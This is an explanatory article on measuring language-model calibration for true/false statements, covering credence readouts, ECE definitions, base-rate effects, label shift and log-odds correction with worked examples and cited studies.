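# Measuring whether language models are calibrated on true/false statements: label balance, missing ground truth and how to control for them

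## Propositions, credences and calibration

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the forecast events happen. The idea comes from meteorology. Over a long run of forecasts that give an 80% chance of rain, it should rain about 80% of the time, though one dry day does not refute a single forecast. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that checks 123 rain forecasts this way. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, so those forecasts were a little too low.

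The same check works for a language model, a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can answer questions. An evaluator collects statements, establishes which are true, and compares that with the probability the model gives each one. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports this check on models at the AI company Anthropic. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on true/false questions except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

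These results matter in practice because software acts on these probabilities, usually through a threshold. If wrongly flagging a claim is four times as bad as missing one, the best policy is to flag only claims with probabilities above 0.8, as Silva Filho and colleagues work out. This holds only if claims given a probability of 0.8 turn out positive 80% of the time. A calibration score is meant to test this, but it also depends on which statements the evaluator picked, how the question was worded and who decided what is true, so it can mislead readers about the model.

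### Statements, labels and credences

A binary proposition is a claim that is either true or false, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". A test set consists of sentences that express such claims, each with a label of 1 for true or 0 for false. The label is a record of the truth and can be wrong. The base rate, π, is the share of statements in the set that are true. If seven out of ten statements are true, π is 0.7.

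A credence is the probability that a statement is true, as measured from a model's answer, token probabilities or internal activations. Each of these is a different measurement. As Li, He and Li (2026) write in *Beyond Calibration*, "An LLM [large language model] has no single probability for an answer."

The first measurement uses the model's output probabilities. At every step, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question and a proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read off the probability of (A). "Yes" can appear as several tokens, with or without a capital or a leading space, so Li and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the spellings they found among the 100 most likely tokens and rescaled the totals for "yes" and "no" to sum to one. If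 the spellings of "yes" total 0.54 and those of "no" total 0.36, the credence is 0.54/0.90 = 0.6.

The probability read from the model also depends on temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the output distribution. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model with further training on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated at the ordinary setting, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. Instead of reading the probability directly, an evaluator can ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers. For one-token answers under plain random sampling, the frequencies converge on the token probabilities, so this is just a slower way to estimate the same number.

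In the second measurement, the evaluator asks the model to state its confidence as a percentage and takes the reply at face value. Many commercial models expose only text, so this is the only option for them. Its weakness is that the reply can change with how the evaluator asks. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small open models how confident they were in their own answers, once on a scale from 0 to 100 and once with five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". The rank correlation between the two was 0.13. On the numeric scale, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to compare.

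For the third, a researcher records the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes while processing a sentence, and fits a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from them. The probe's probabilities can be better calibrated than the ones the model states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the two on one model's answers to forecasting questions. Answers with a stated probability of 0.93 were correct only 70% of the time, while the probe's probabilities stayed close to the observed frequencies. The comparison is a little uneven, because the probe is trained on labelled examples and the model states its probabilities without that training.

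The assessment of a model can depend on how its credences are obtained. Li and colleagues gave one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, statements and their denials. The two credences in each pair should sum to one, but the sum was off by 0.293 on average when the credences came from token probabilities and by 0.122 when the model stated them.

### Is any of these the model's belief?

In philosophy, a credence is a mental state, a degree of confidence that helps explain how someone acts. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who ascribe credences to models mostly mean it literally, that the existence of such states is plausible but unproven, and that the usual measurements might miss them even if they exist. A stated percentage is a random sample from the replies the model could have given. A token probability applies to a piece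 of text, and it is unclear how to derive a degree of confidence in a proposition from it. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, but not that the model has anything like a belief.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) considers one option, which is to define a model's credence in a proposition as the probability that its next token is "yes" when someone asks it whether the proposition is true. This definition gives every proposition a number, but whether the numbers behave like degrees of belief still has to be tested.

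*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria, each a matter of degree, for testing whether an internal representation is belief-like. The representation should be accurate on statements whose truth the model can be expected to have learned. It should be coherent, so that a sentence and its paraphrase are represented alike and degrees of confidence obey the probability axioms. It should be uniform, so that one decoding method works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. It should also contribute to the model's output, which researchers can check by altering the representation and seeing whether performance drops.

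Accuracy alone is a weak standard, as Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier experiments showed. They took probes that did well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and added negated sentences to the test. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after some training on other negations. The probes had apparently learned to detect a property that coincided with truth in the original data. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any current model meets their standards.

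It is also unclear what a model's stated confidence measures. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether the number repeats the token probabilities or reflects a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later either commit to the answer or abstain. Across four models without step-by-step reasoning, the rating predicted whether the model would commit considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities showed no reliable gap between the two. The experiment tested models' confidence in their own answers, so applying the result to statements written by someone else requires a further assumption, though there is no obvious reason why stated confidence would be less mixed with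 commitment there.

Researchers can still measure calibration despite this dispute, because any number between 0 and 1 can be compared with the labels. For that purpose, a credence is whatever number the chosen readout assigns. But the dispute limits what we can conclude from a good score. Keeling and Street quote the warning that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

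### Calculating a calibration error

Formally, credences are calibrated if, for every value s, a fraction s of the statements with credence s are true:

P(y = 1 | p = s) = s

Here y is the label and p is the credence. The definition has to refer to groups of statements because, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains, we observe only the label of a single case, never its true probability. A credence of 0.7 in one statement differs from the label by 0.3 if the statement is true and by 0.7 if it is false, however good the model is.

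Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from meeting the definition of calibration. The evaluator sorts the statements into bins by credence, finds the gap between the average credence and the share of true statements in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of statements in it. In a simple example, there are ten statements and two bins, one for credences below 0.5 and one for credences above, and the model gives the same credence to every statement in a bin.

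| Credence | Statements | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

ECE = (5/10 × 0.2) + (5/10 × 0.2) = 0.2

Much of the literature uses the name ECE for a different quantity. According to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), the original 2015 formulation did not specify how to form the bins or handle several classes. An influential 2017 paper then used equal-width bins and only the probability of the predicted class. That version, confidence ECE, compares the probability of the model's most probable answer with how often that answer is correct.

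The model gives five of the ten statements a credence of 0.2, which counts as answering "false" with confidence 0.8, and three of those answers are correct. It gives the other five a credence of 0.8, which counts as answering "true" with confidence 0.8, and all five are correct. All ten answers therefore fall in one bin with confidence 0.8, and eight of them are correct, so confidence ECE is zero.

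Both calculations are correct. Every credence in the example is 0.2 too low, so the model is overconfident when it leans towards "false" and underconfident when it leans towards "true", and pooling the two groups cancels these errors. The ten statements are a counterexample to Silva Filho and colleagues, who introduce the two definitions of calibration as equivalent when there are only two classes. An evaluator who reports "ECE" on true/false data therefore needs to state which definition they used, as well as how they binned the predictions. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while others use bins of equal width.

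Two other scores are common in this field. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between credence and label, so lower is better. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, and the ten statements score 0.16. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random true statement gets a higher credence than a random false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and the ten statements score 18 out of 21 pairs, or 0.86.

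AUROC depends only on the ranking, so adding 0.1 to every credence in the example would leave it unchanged while halving the ECE.

### Calibrated answers average to the base rate

In the example the credences average 0.5, while seven of the ten statements are true. That mismatch alone proves that the answers are not calibrated on this set. If a fraction p of the statements at each credence p are true, then E[y | p] = p, and averaging over the whole set gives

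π = E[y] = E[E[y | p]] = E[p]

If a model is calibrated, its mean credence equals the base rate. Vovk and Petej (2012) derive this property in *Venn-Abers Predictors* and use its older name, "unbiasedness in the large". Comparing the two values checks calibration without bins, but passing is weak evidence, because errors in different parts of the range can cancel in the average (Lane, 2025, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*). Lane also notes that when 60% of cases are positive, a classifier that always answers 0.6 has a perfect ECE even though it doesn't distinguish between any cases.

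The equation implies that a calibration score depends on the set of statements as well as on the model. Suppose a model gives credence 0.8 to ten statements and eight are true, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. If four of the true statements are removed, four of the remaining six are true, a share of 0.67, and the model is overconfident by 0.13 even though neither the model nor its answers have changed.

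A model is calibrated only relative to a set of statements. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) defines calibration with respect to a distribution of questions and labels, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, note that their definition "depends crucially on the distribution". Kadavath and colleagues built their true/false set by pairing the correct answer to each question with one randomly chosen wrong answer, which fixes the base rate at 0.5, so their favourable result applies to that mixture.

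The model's handling of evidence is only one possible cause of a calibration gap. The credences may really be too extreme (overconfidence) or too close to the middle (underconfidence). The gap may also be an artifact of the base rate, the share of true statements in the test set. Response bias, a tendency to favour one answer word, position or verdict regardless of the statement, can shift the credences. Some labels may be wrong. The sample may also be small, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives a positive expected error for even a perfectly calibrated predictor on any finite sample.

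The results for the ten statements are consistent with all of these explanations. The model may misjudge evidence in the way the two bins suggest, or its credences may be calibrated for a balanced set rather than one in which seven of ten statements are true. A general bias towards "false" would also make every credence too low. If one false statement in each bin were labelled true, that would account for the entire gap. Chance could also be responsible, since if a calibrated model gives 0.8 to each of five independent statements, all five will be true about a third of the time.

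## How the share of true statements changes a calibration score

The base rate is the easiest to analyse of the possible causes of a calibration gap, because Bayes' rule gives the exact size of its effect under one assumption. For example, a model might give a credence of 0.8 to 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones, and a credence of 0.2 to all the others.

An evaluator tests this two-answer model on 1,000 statements, half of them true. The model gives a credence of 0.8 to 400 of the 500 true statements and 100 of the 500 false ones, so 80% of the statements with credence 0.8 are true. Likewise, 20% of those with credence 0.2 are true, so the ECE is zero.

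The evaluator then tests the model on another 1,000 statements, of which only 200 are true. The model treats true and false statements just as before.

| Credence | True statements | False statements | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 160 | 160 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 640 | 0.059 | 0.141 |

ECE = (0.32 × 0.30) + (0.68 × 0.141) = 0.192

The AUROC is 0.8 on both sets. A random true statement gets a higher credence than a random false one 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and ties with it 32% of the time. Ties count half, which gives 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of true and false statements. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith et al., 2025) explains that AUROC measures how well an ideally calibrated version of the scores would perform, so it cannot detect miscalibration.

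Both credences are too high on the second set, so the ECE is simply the mean credence minus the base rate, 0.392 − 0.2. The same reasoning gives a general formula. If a model answers a or 1 − a, and leans the right way a fraction a of the time, then

ECE = 2a(1 − a) × |1 − 2π|

With 20% true statements, a model that favors the correct answer 99% of the time has an ECE of 0.012, while one that knows nothing and always answers 0.5 has an ECE of 0.3. Both are perfectly calibrated on a balanced set. An unbalanced set therefore makes less accurate models look worse calibrated, which matters when comparing a small model with a large one. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) illustrates a harmless change in class balance with two well-separated clusters of data. One class falls from 70% to 30% of cases, and a model that separates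 the original data well still works on the new data.

### The log-odds shift

Bayes' rule, written in odds, explains these numbers. For statements that receive credence p,

P(true | p) / P(false | p) = π/(1 − π) × P(p | true) / P(p | false)

The left side is the odds that such a statement is true. On the right, π/(1 − π) is the odds that a statement is true before seeing the model's answer. The other factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the model gives this answer to true statements than to false ones. For the answer 0.8, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

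Suppose the base rate changes from π to π′, but the model still gives each answer to the same fraction of true statements and to the same fraction of false ones. Statisticians call this assumption label shift. The likelihood ratio is then the same on both sets, so it cancels when we divide the new odds by the old odds. Taking logarithms, and writing logit(x) for log(x/(1 − x)), gives

logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(π′) − logit(π)

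If the model was calibrated on the old set when it gave credence p, it would need to give p′ instead to be calibrated on the new one. Moving from 50% to 20% true statements subtracts 1.386 from every log-odds. The answer 0.8 has log-odds of 1.386, so it moves to 0, a probability of 0.5. The answer 0.2 moves from −1.386 to −2.773, a probability of 0.059. These two probabilities are the shares in the table.

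The shift is constant in log-odds but not in probability. It lowers 0.8 by 0.30 and 0.99 by only 0.03.

*Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) traces the probability form of this correction to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues, and notes that a special case for logistic regression was known by 1979. Credit analysts use the correction when they expect the share of defaulting borrowers to change.

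The rule also applies to models that aren't calibrated. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) prove in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* that the observed share of positive cases in each bin changes in the same way, whatever the credences in that bin. If 70% of the statements a model gives a credence of 0.8 are true on a balanced set, 37% of them are true on a set with 20% true statements.

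The rule also fits the earlier example, in which seven of the ten statements were true. With that share of true statements, a model calibrated on balanced sets should be right to expect the following: 90% of the statements it rates 0.8 are true, and 37% of those it rates 0.2. The observed shares were 100% and 40%. Ten statements are weak evidence, but the base rate alone could account for most of the gap between the model's answers and the observed shares.

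### Why confidence ECE stays at zero

On the set with 20% true statements, confidence ECE is zero because errors in opposite directions cancel, as they did with the ten statements. The two-answer model's confidence is always 0.8, but it is correct in 50% of the 320 cases where it answers "true" and 94% of the 680 where it answers "false". Overconfidence on "true" answers contributes 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096, and underconfidence on "false" answers contributes 0.68 × 0.141 = 0.096 in the opposite direction.

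The errors cancel exactly because the model is right equally often on true and false statements, so its accuracy is 80% for any mixture of the two. Without that symmetry, they may not cancel. For example, a model that is right on 90% of true statements and 70% of false ones would be calibrated on a balanced set if it gave a probability of 0.75 to statements it judged true and 0.125 to those it judged false. Its confidences would then be 0.75 and 0.875. With ten equal-width bins, these fall in separate bins, so the errors don't cancel, and both confidence ECE and ordinary ECE are 0.19 on the set with 20% true statements. A confidence ECE near zero is therefore poor evidence that the base rate has not hurt calibration.

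*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) lists confidence calibration and classwise calibration among the weaker notions of calibration. Classwise calibration checks the probability of each class separately, and with two classes it is the only one of the two that is equivalent to full calibration. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that models classifying clinical conditions have much larger calibration errors for the positive class than for the negative class, regardless of the number of bins.

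### Balancing the set is a choice of population

A model that is calibrated on an unbalanced set can also be miscalibrated on a balanced one. Suppose a second model answers 0.5 where the two-answer model answers 0.8, and 0.059 where that model answers 0.2. It is perfectly calibrated when 20% of statements are true. On a balanced set, however, 80% of the statements it scores at 0.5 are true, and 20% of those it scores at 0.059 are true. Its ECE is then (0.5 × 0.30) + (0.5 × 0.141) = 0.22.

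The two models draw the same distinctions between statements and have the same AUROC. They differ only in the base rate their answers suit, so one scores better on a balanced test and the other on a test with 20% true statements. Balancing a test set fixes the base rate at 0.5 but doesn't remove its influence on the score. That value is reasonable if half the statements in the population of interest are true, or if the evaluator wants a fixed convention for comparing models, but it is no more neutral than any other.

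An evaluator can also estimate the score at other base rates without collecting new labels. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) does this by reweighting labelled data from the original set. In the two-answer example, giving each true statement in the balanced set a weight of 0.4 and each false one a weight of 1.6 makes the 500 true and 500 false statements count as 200 and 800, and the ECE becomes 0.192. Like the formula, this method assumes label shift.

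### When the gap counts as a fault

Whatever its cause, a gap harms anyone who acts on the credences. A fact-checker who used the two-answer model on the second set and flagged claims at a credence of 0.8 would be right only half the time. Whether the gap is also a fault in the model depends on what information the model had.

If the prompt states that one statement in five is true, a good reasoner would use this and answer 0.5 instead of 0.8, and 0.059 instead of 0.2. A model that still answers 0.8 or 0.2 has ignored relevant evidence, and its ECE of 0.192 measures a real failure. A model that shifts its log-odds by only half the required amount answers 0.67 or 0.11, and its ECE falls to 0.089.

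A model that isn't told the base rate can sometimes work it out from labelled examples in the prompt, or even from unlabelled statements if there are many of them. The two-answer model gives 0.8 to a fraction 0.2 + 0.6π of the statements, so if 32% of its answers are 0.8, π must be 0.2. This inference requires knowing how often the answers are wrong. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, analyse a classifier with two outputs, c and 1 − c, and show that a standard estimate of the new base rate is correct only if the classifier was calibrated on the old set. An overconfident model that answered 0.9 instead of 0.8 and 0.1 instead of 0.2 would estimate π as 0.275 rather than 0.2. It seems fair to expect a model to adjust after hundreds of statements in one conversation, but not after five.

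Many evaluations put each statement in a separate conversation and reveal nothing about the set. The model then cannot infer the base rate, and no rule for assigning credences can be calibrated on both sets, because the same statement would need a credence of 0.8 in one and 0.5 in the other. In that case, the gap is purely a base-rate artifact. The model also has no obvious default to use, because it is hard to say how often statements are true in general. If every statement is counted along with its denial, exactly half are true, but most sentences in an encyclopedia are true.

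It is also hard to find out a model's default. For models not trained on the task, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, use an "implicit prior", the average of a model's predictions on a sample of cases. For one commercial system, Jev, the implicit prior for the neutral class was 41% on a set of financial news sentences, of which 59.5% were neutral. Such averages can mislead. The two-answer model's credences average 0.392 on the set with 20% true statements, which matches neither that set's base rate nor the base rate of 0.5 at which the model is calibrated. Iqbal and colleagues also warn that their method has no guarantee for a miscalibrated model, and they treat it as a correction to test by experiment.

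### When label shift fails

Label shift holds by design when an evaluator changes the share of true statements by randomly removing or duplicating statements from one labelled pool and asks about each statement separately. Otherwise it is an assumption. Garg and colleagues explain that the assumption suits problems in which the label causes the evidence, as a disease causes symptoms. An epidemic changes how many people are ill but not their symptoms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) object that mutations and partly effective drugs can change the symptoms too, and that the assumption is often unrealistic as well as unverifiable.

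With statements, the assumption fails when the additional false ones come from a different process. Suppose an evaluator begins with 200 true and 200 false statements and adds 600 false ones that another language model wrote to sound plausible. The two-answer model answers the original statements as before, but gives 0.8 to half of the new ones. Of the statements it gives 0.8, only 32% are true, while the log-odds shift predicts 50%. Of those it gives 0.2, 8% are true, while the shift predicts 5.9%. The ECE is 0.30 instead of the 0.192 expected from the shift, and the additional error reflects the model's real difficulty with plausible falsehoods.

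The AUROC also falls in this case, from 0.8 to 0.69. Tasche shows that label shift leaves AUROC unchanged, so a change too large to be chance rules out label shift. Other changes to the set can also leave AUROC unchanged, so an unchanged AUROC doesn't prove that label shift holds.

Knowing the new base rate is not enough to choose a correction, because many adjustments make the average credence match it. On the set with 20% true statements, an evaluator could multiply both of the two-answer model's credences by 0.51, to get 0.41 and 0.10. The new credences average 0.2, which matches the share of true statements, but statements given 0.41 are true 50% of the time and those given 0.10 are true 5.9% of the time. Tasche argues that recalibrating to a new base rate has no unique solution unless one assumes a particular kind of distribution shift.

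The base rate can also change through covariate shift, which *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines as a change in the mix of inputs while the probability of each label, given the input, stays the same. Suppose an evaluator changes the topics so that 10% of statements, instead of half, receive a credence of 0.8 and the rest receive 0.2, while statements at each credence are true as often as before. The base rate falls to 26%, but the ECE stays at zero, so applying the log-odds shift would introduce an error. The AUROC falls to 0.64 because most true statements now get the same low credence as most false ones.

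van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, connects the two kinds of shift to causal order. When a model predicts a cause from its effects, as in diagnosis, AUROC carries over to a new population and calibration does not. When it predicts an effect from its causes, as in forecasting a patient's survival, calibration carries over and AUROC does not. If a third factor causes both, neither carries over. Simulations with diagnostic models at disease rates of 20%, 33% and 50% behaved as the theory predicts. The evidence from real models is thinner. In data from published cardiovascular models, AUROC varied more for prognostic models, which also agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnostic ones.

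This distinction is also useful for statements. If a test author decides whether an item will be true or false before writing it, label shift is plausible. Kadavath and colleagues built their balanced set in roughly this way. If an evaluator instead collects claims from websites and checks them afterwards, the website influences both the wording and the truth of a claim. A different mix of websites can then change the wording of the claims, the share that are true, and the relationship between the two.

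### Experiments with changed base rates

The clearest experimental evidence comes from medicine, where disease rates differ between hospitals and between training data and practice. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski et al., 2023) trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks and compared their calibration on a balanced test set and on sets where the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance.

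Godau and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, a common repair that divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It was not enough because it can only multiply the log-odds by a common factor. In the two-answer model, for example, log-odds of 1.386 and −1.386 need to become 0 and −2.773, which no single factor can do. Adding a constant for each class and weighting the calibration data by the expected disease rates kept the error close to zero. The problem appears to get little attention in practice, as only one of 53 papers that used the same data explicitly mentioned recalibration.

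When a disease is rare, medical researchers often change the base rate in training by balancing the data, hoping that the model will detect the disease better. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, evaluating the models at the natural rates. AUROC fell by only 0.002 to 0.010, while the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. In one of the datasets, 4% of patients have undiagnosed diabetes. If a model were perfectly calibrated on a balanced version of that dataset, the log-odds shift implies that patients with a predicted risk of 50% would actually have a risk of 4%, and those with a predicted risk of 80% would have a risk of 14%.

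Other studies found errors in the same direction. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on rebalancing, including a study of 1,566 clinical models. In that study, random resampling generally did not raise AUROC and led to overestimated risks. The review also describes simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which later recalibration could not always correct the resulting errors. This suggests that rebalancing sometimes changes more than the base rate. For example, SMOTE, a popular method, creates new positive cases by interpolating between real ones, so the positive cases in the training data differ somewhat from those in the population.

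Adding a constant to a probe's log-odds will not fix overconfidence caused by overfitting. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) simulated a linear classifier with 10,000 training examples, 4,000 features and a minority class of 15%. The classifier separated its training examples perfectly, but only by pushing those that would have overlapped out to the edge of their class. This affected more than half of the minority class, so accuracy fell most on new minority cases. The same pattern appeared when they trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for film reviews. Probes for truth are often linear classifiers too, with thousands of features and relatively few labelled statements.

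There is less direct evidence for language models, and the effects are smaller. Iqbal and colleagues tested systems that assign probabilities to a list of options. They used five datasets with between 3 and 150 classes and resampled the test data to change the class frequencies. Calibration error mostly rose by less than 1.5 percentage points under moderate shifts, and by up to 4.8 points under strong ones. These figures may understate the change in the individual probabilities because they are based on confidence ECE, in which errors on different classes can cancel.

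Their results also show that the base rate can account for only a small part of a large calibration error. On a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, Jev's average calibration error under moderate shift was 0.271. Correcting for class frequencies without using labels reduced it only to 0.254, while a method that also used labelled examples to recalibrate the model reduced it to 0.071.

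## Choosing the propositions and the share that are true

Few evaluators choose a base rate directly. They choose a way of collecting statements, and the base rate follows from it.

| How the evaluator builds the set | Share of true statements |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to each question plus one random wrong answer | 50% |
| Every option of a four-option question, judged separately | 25% |
| The model's own answers | The model's accuracy |
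| True statements, each with k altered false versions | 1/(1 + k) |
| Claims or results collected from an existing source | Unknown until someone checks them |
| Forecasting questions with known outcomes | Often about 30% |

The method also affects how plausible the false statements are and how their wording differs from that of the true ones, and the log-odds shift doesn't correct for either effect.

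### One question format, two kinds of set

Kadavath and colleagues asked their models the same true/false question about two kinds of set. The first was made from multiple-choice questions in BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks. Half of its propositions were true, and the largest model was well calibrated on it. For the second, the models judged their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, programming tasks and questions that asked for the missing word in a passage. Calibration here was poor when the prompt contained no worked examples. Credences were typically close to 0.5, although correct answers tended to get higher credences than incorrect ones.

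The two sets differed in difficulty as well as base rate. A random wrong option is often easier to reject than a model's own mistake, because the model gave that mistake a reasonable probability. Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge answers written by models of other sizes. Answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the judge.

Worked examples helped a lot and improved calibration more than AUROC. With 20 examples drawn at random from the same test, the models' judgments of their own answers were reasonably well calibrated.

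One possible reason is that the examples reveal the base rate, though this is an inference from the results, not a finding of Kadavath and colleagues. If four of the 20 examples are true, the model can estimate the base rate at 20%, with a standard error of about nine percentage points. Adjusting for the base rate could improve calibration but would leave AUROC unchanged. Calibration was worse with their alternative prompt than with the 20 examples, which is consistent with this explanation. The alternative prompt has six fixed examples, three true and three false, so it suggests a base rate of one half however accurate the model is.

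There are other possible explanations. Twenty examples from the test may help more because they give the model more information about the task than six general ones. Credences that cluster around 0.5 also need to be spread out, and the log-odds shift doesn't do that. An evaluator could distinguish between the explanations by giving a model 20 examples from the same task in two runs, with half of the examples true in the first run and the task's natural share true in the second. If base-rate information is what matters, calibration should be clearly better in the second run.

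Some of the smaller models looked well calibrated only because they got nearly every arithmetic, maths and programming question wrong, which made a credence near zero right almost every time.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer it correctly. After training only on trivia, the classifier ranked arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training raised the AUROC to 0.987 and cut the Brier score to 0.042. A difference between tasks in the base rate of correct answers may partly explain the improvement in Brier score, though the classifier also got better at separating questions the model would answer correctly from those it wouldn't.

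### Judging a model's own answers

When the statements are a model's own answers, each model judges a different set of statements. Suppose two models judge their answers exactly as the two-answer model judges statements, but one answers half the questions correctly and the other 90%. The first has an ECE of zero and the second 0.256, although they judge equally well. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing methods only within one model. The model writes ten answers to each question, and the share that are correct becomes the target for its credence. To compare models, an evaluator can instead have them all judge the same fixed pool of answers.

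Later results for this kind of self-evaluation are mostly less favourable. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs close to guessing, between 0.51 and 0.61, for three models on questions about tables. One of them, a Gemini model, scored 0.507 with self-evaluation and 0.812 when it stated its confidence in words.

Balancing the set does not guarantee a good result either. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models, each before and after instruction tuning, on a balanced set of 48,680 short statements in eight languages. Asking the models whether each statement was true or false gave an average ECE of 0.339 and an AUROC of 0.591. These results were poor partly because the score used only the probability of "True". Rescaling the probabilities of "True" and "False" to sum to one cut the ECE to 0.206 and raised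 the AUROC to 0.694.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models about each option in turn for four-option questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Exactly one option is correct, so the credences for each question should sum to 100%. When the chat showed the answer as the user's, the average sum was between 135% and 243%, depending on how they measured confidence. When it showed the same answer as the model's own, the average sum was between 198% and 315%. The base rate can't explain this difference, because the statements were identical. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in answers presented as its own, by 8 to 22 percentage points.

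A sum above 100% is weaker evidence by itself. The two-answer model, which is perfectly calibrated on balanced sets, would give an average of 0.68 to the correct option and 0.32 to each wrong one, for a total of 164%. But here the prompt listed all four options, which provided enough information to work out the base rate.

Before instruction tuning, some models gave an average probability close to the share of statements that were true. Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.027 on the true/false question, and Gemma 3 4B had 0.021. But Gemma's Brier score was 0.188, which is what a model would get by answering 0.25 every time, so its low ECE is very weak evidence that it can tell true statements from false ones. After tuning, and in the chat format, Gemma's ECE was 0.655.

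### Altered statements and collected claims

Evaluators often make false statements by changing one detail in a true one, such as replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" in "Canberra is the capital of Australia". This keeps the topic and most of the wording the same, and lets the evaluator choose what share of the statements are true. The difficulty depends on the replacement. "Sydney" is harder to reject than "Oslo" because many people believe that Sydney is the capital.

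Adding absurd false statements can improve a calibration score without any change in the model. Suppose a set has an ECE of 0.2, and the evaluator adds an equal number of absurd statements, to all of which the model gives credences near zero. If these fall in a bin of their own, the ECE drops to about 0.1.

Claims collected from real texts are closer to what users will ask about, but someone has to label them before we know what share are true. That share also depends on who collected them. Fact-checkers probably pick doubtful claims, so their archives should contain a higher share of falsehoods than the texts they read.

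Collected data often contain far more of one label than the other. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built a test of 96,000 biological hypotheses from published data. A typical hypothesis is that a given drug increases a given gene's activity in a given cancer cell line. The model receives results from related experiments, but not the result of the experiment itself, which determines the label. Because the source data were imbalanced, Igoe and colleagues selected equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses. They also left out hypotheses dominated by technical artifacts.

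On this balanced set, the probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were too low overall. Their Brier scores were 0.288 and 0.277, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Igoe and colleagues describe this as systematic underconfidence. However, if most such hypotheses are false in the source data, which seems likely, lower probabilities would fit that data better. Part of the apparent underconfidence could then come from the balancing, which would have raised the share of true hypotheses.

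### Forecasting questions

Questions about the future are useful because a model can't have read the answers in its training data, provided that the events happen after that data ends. Usually, well under half of such questions resolve "yes". In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write questions from news articles and company forecasts in autumn 2025. Of the 1,499 questions that passed their filters, 29.1% resolved "yes". They give a similar figure, about 30%, for Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. One reason is that institutions move slowly, so questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no".

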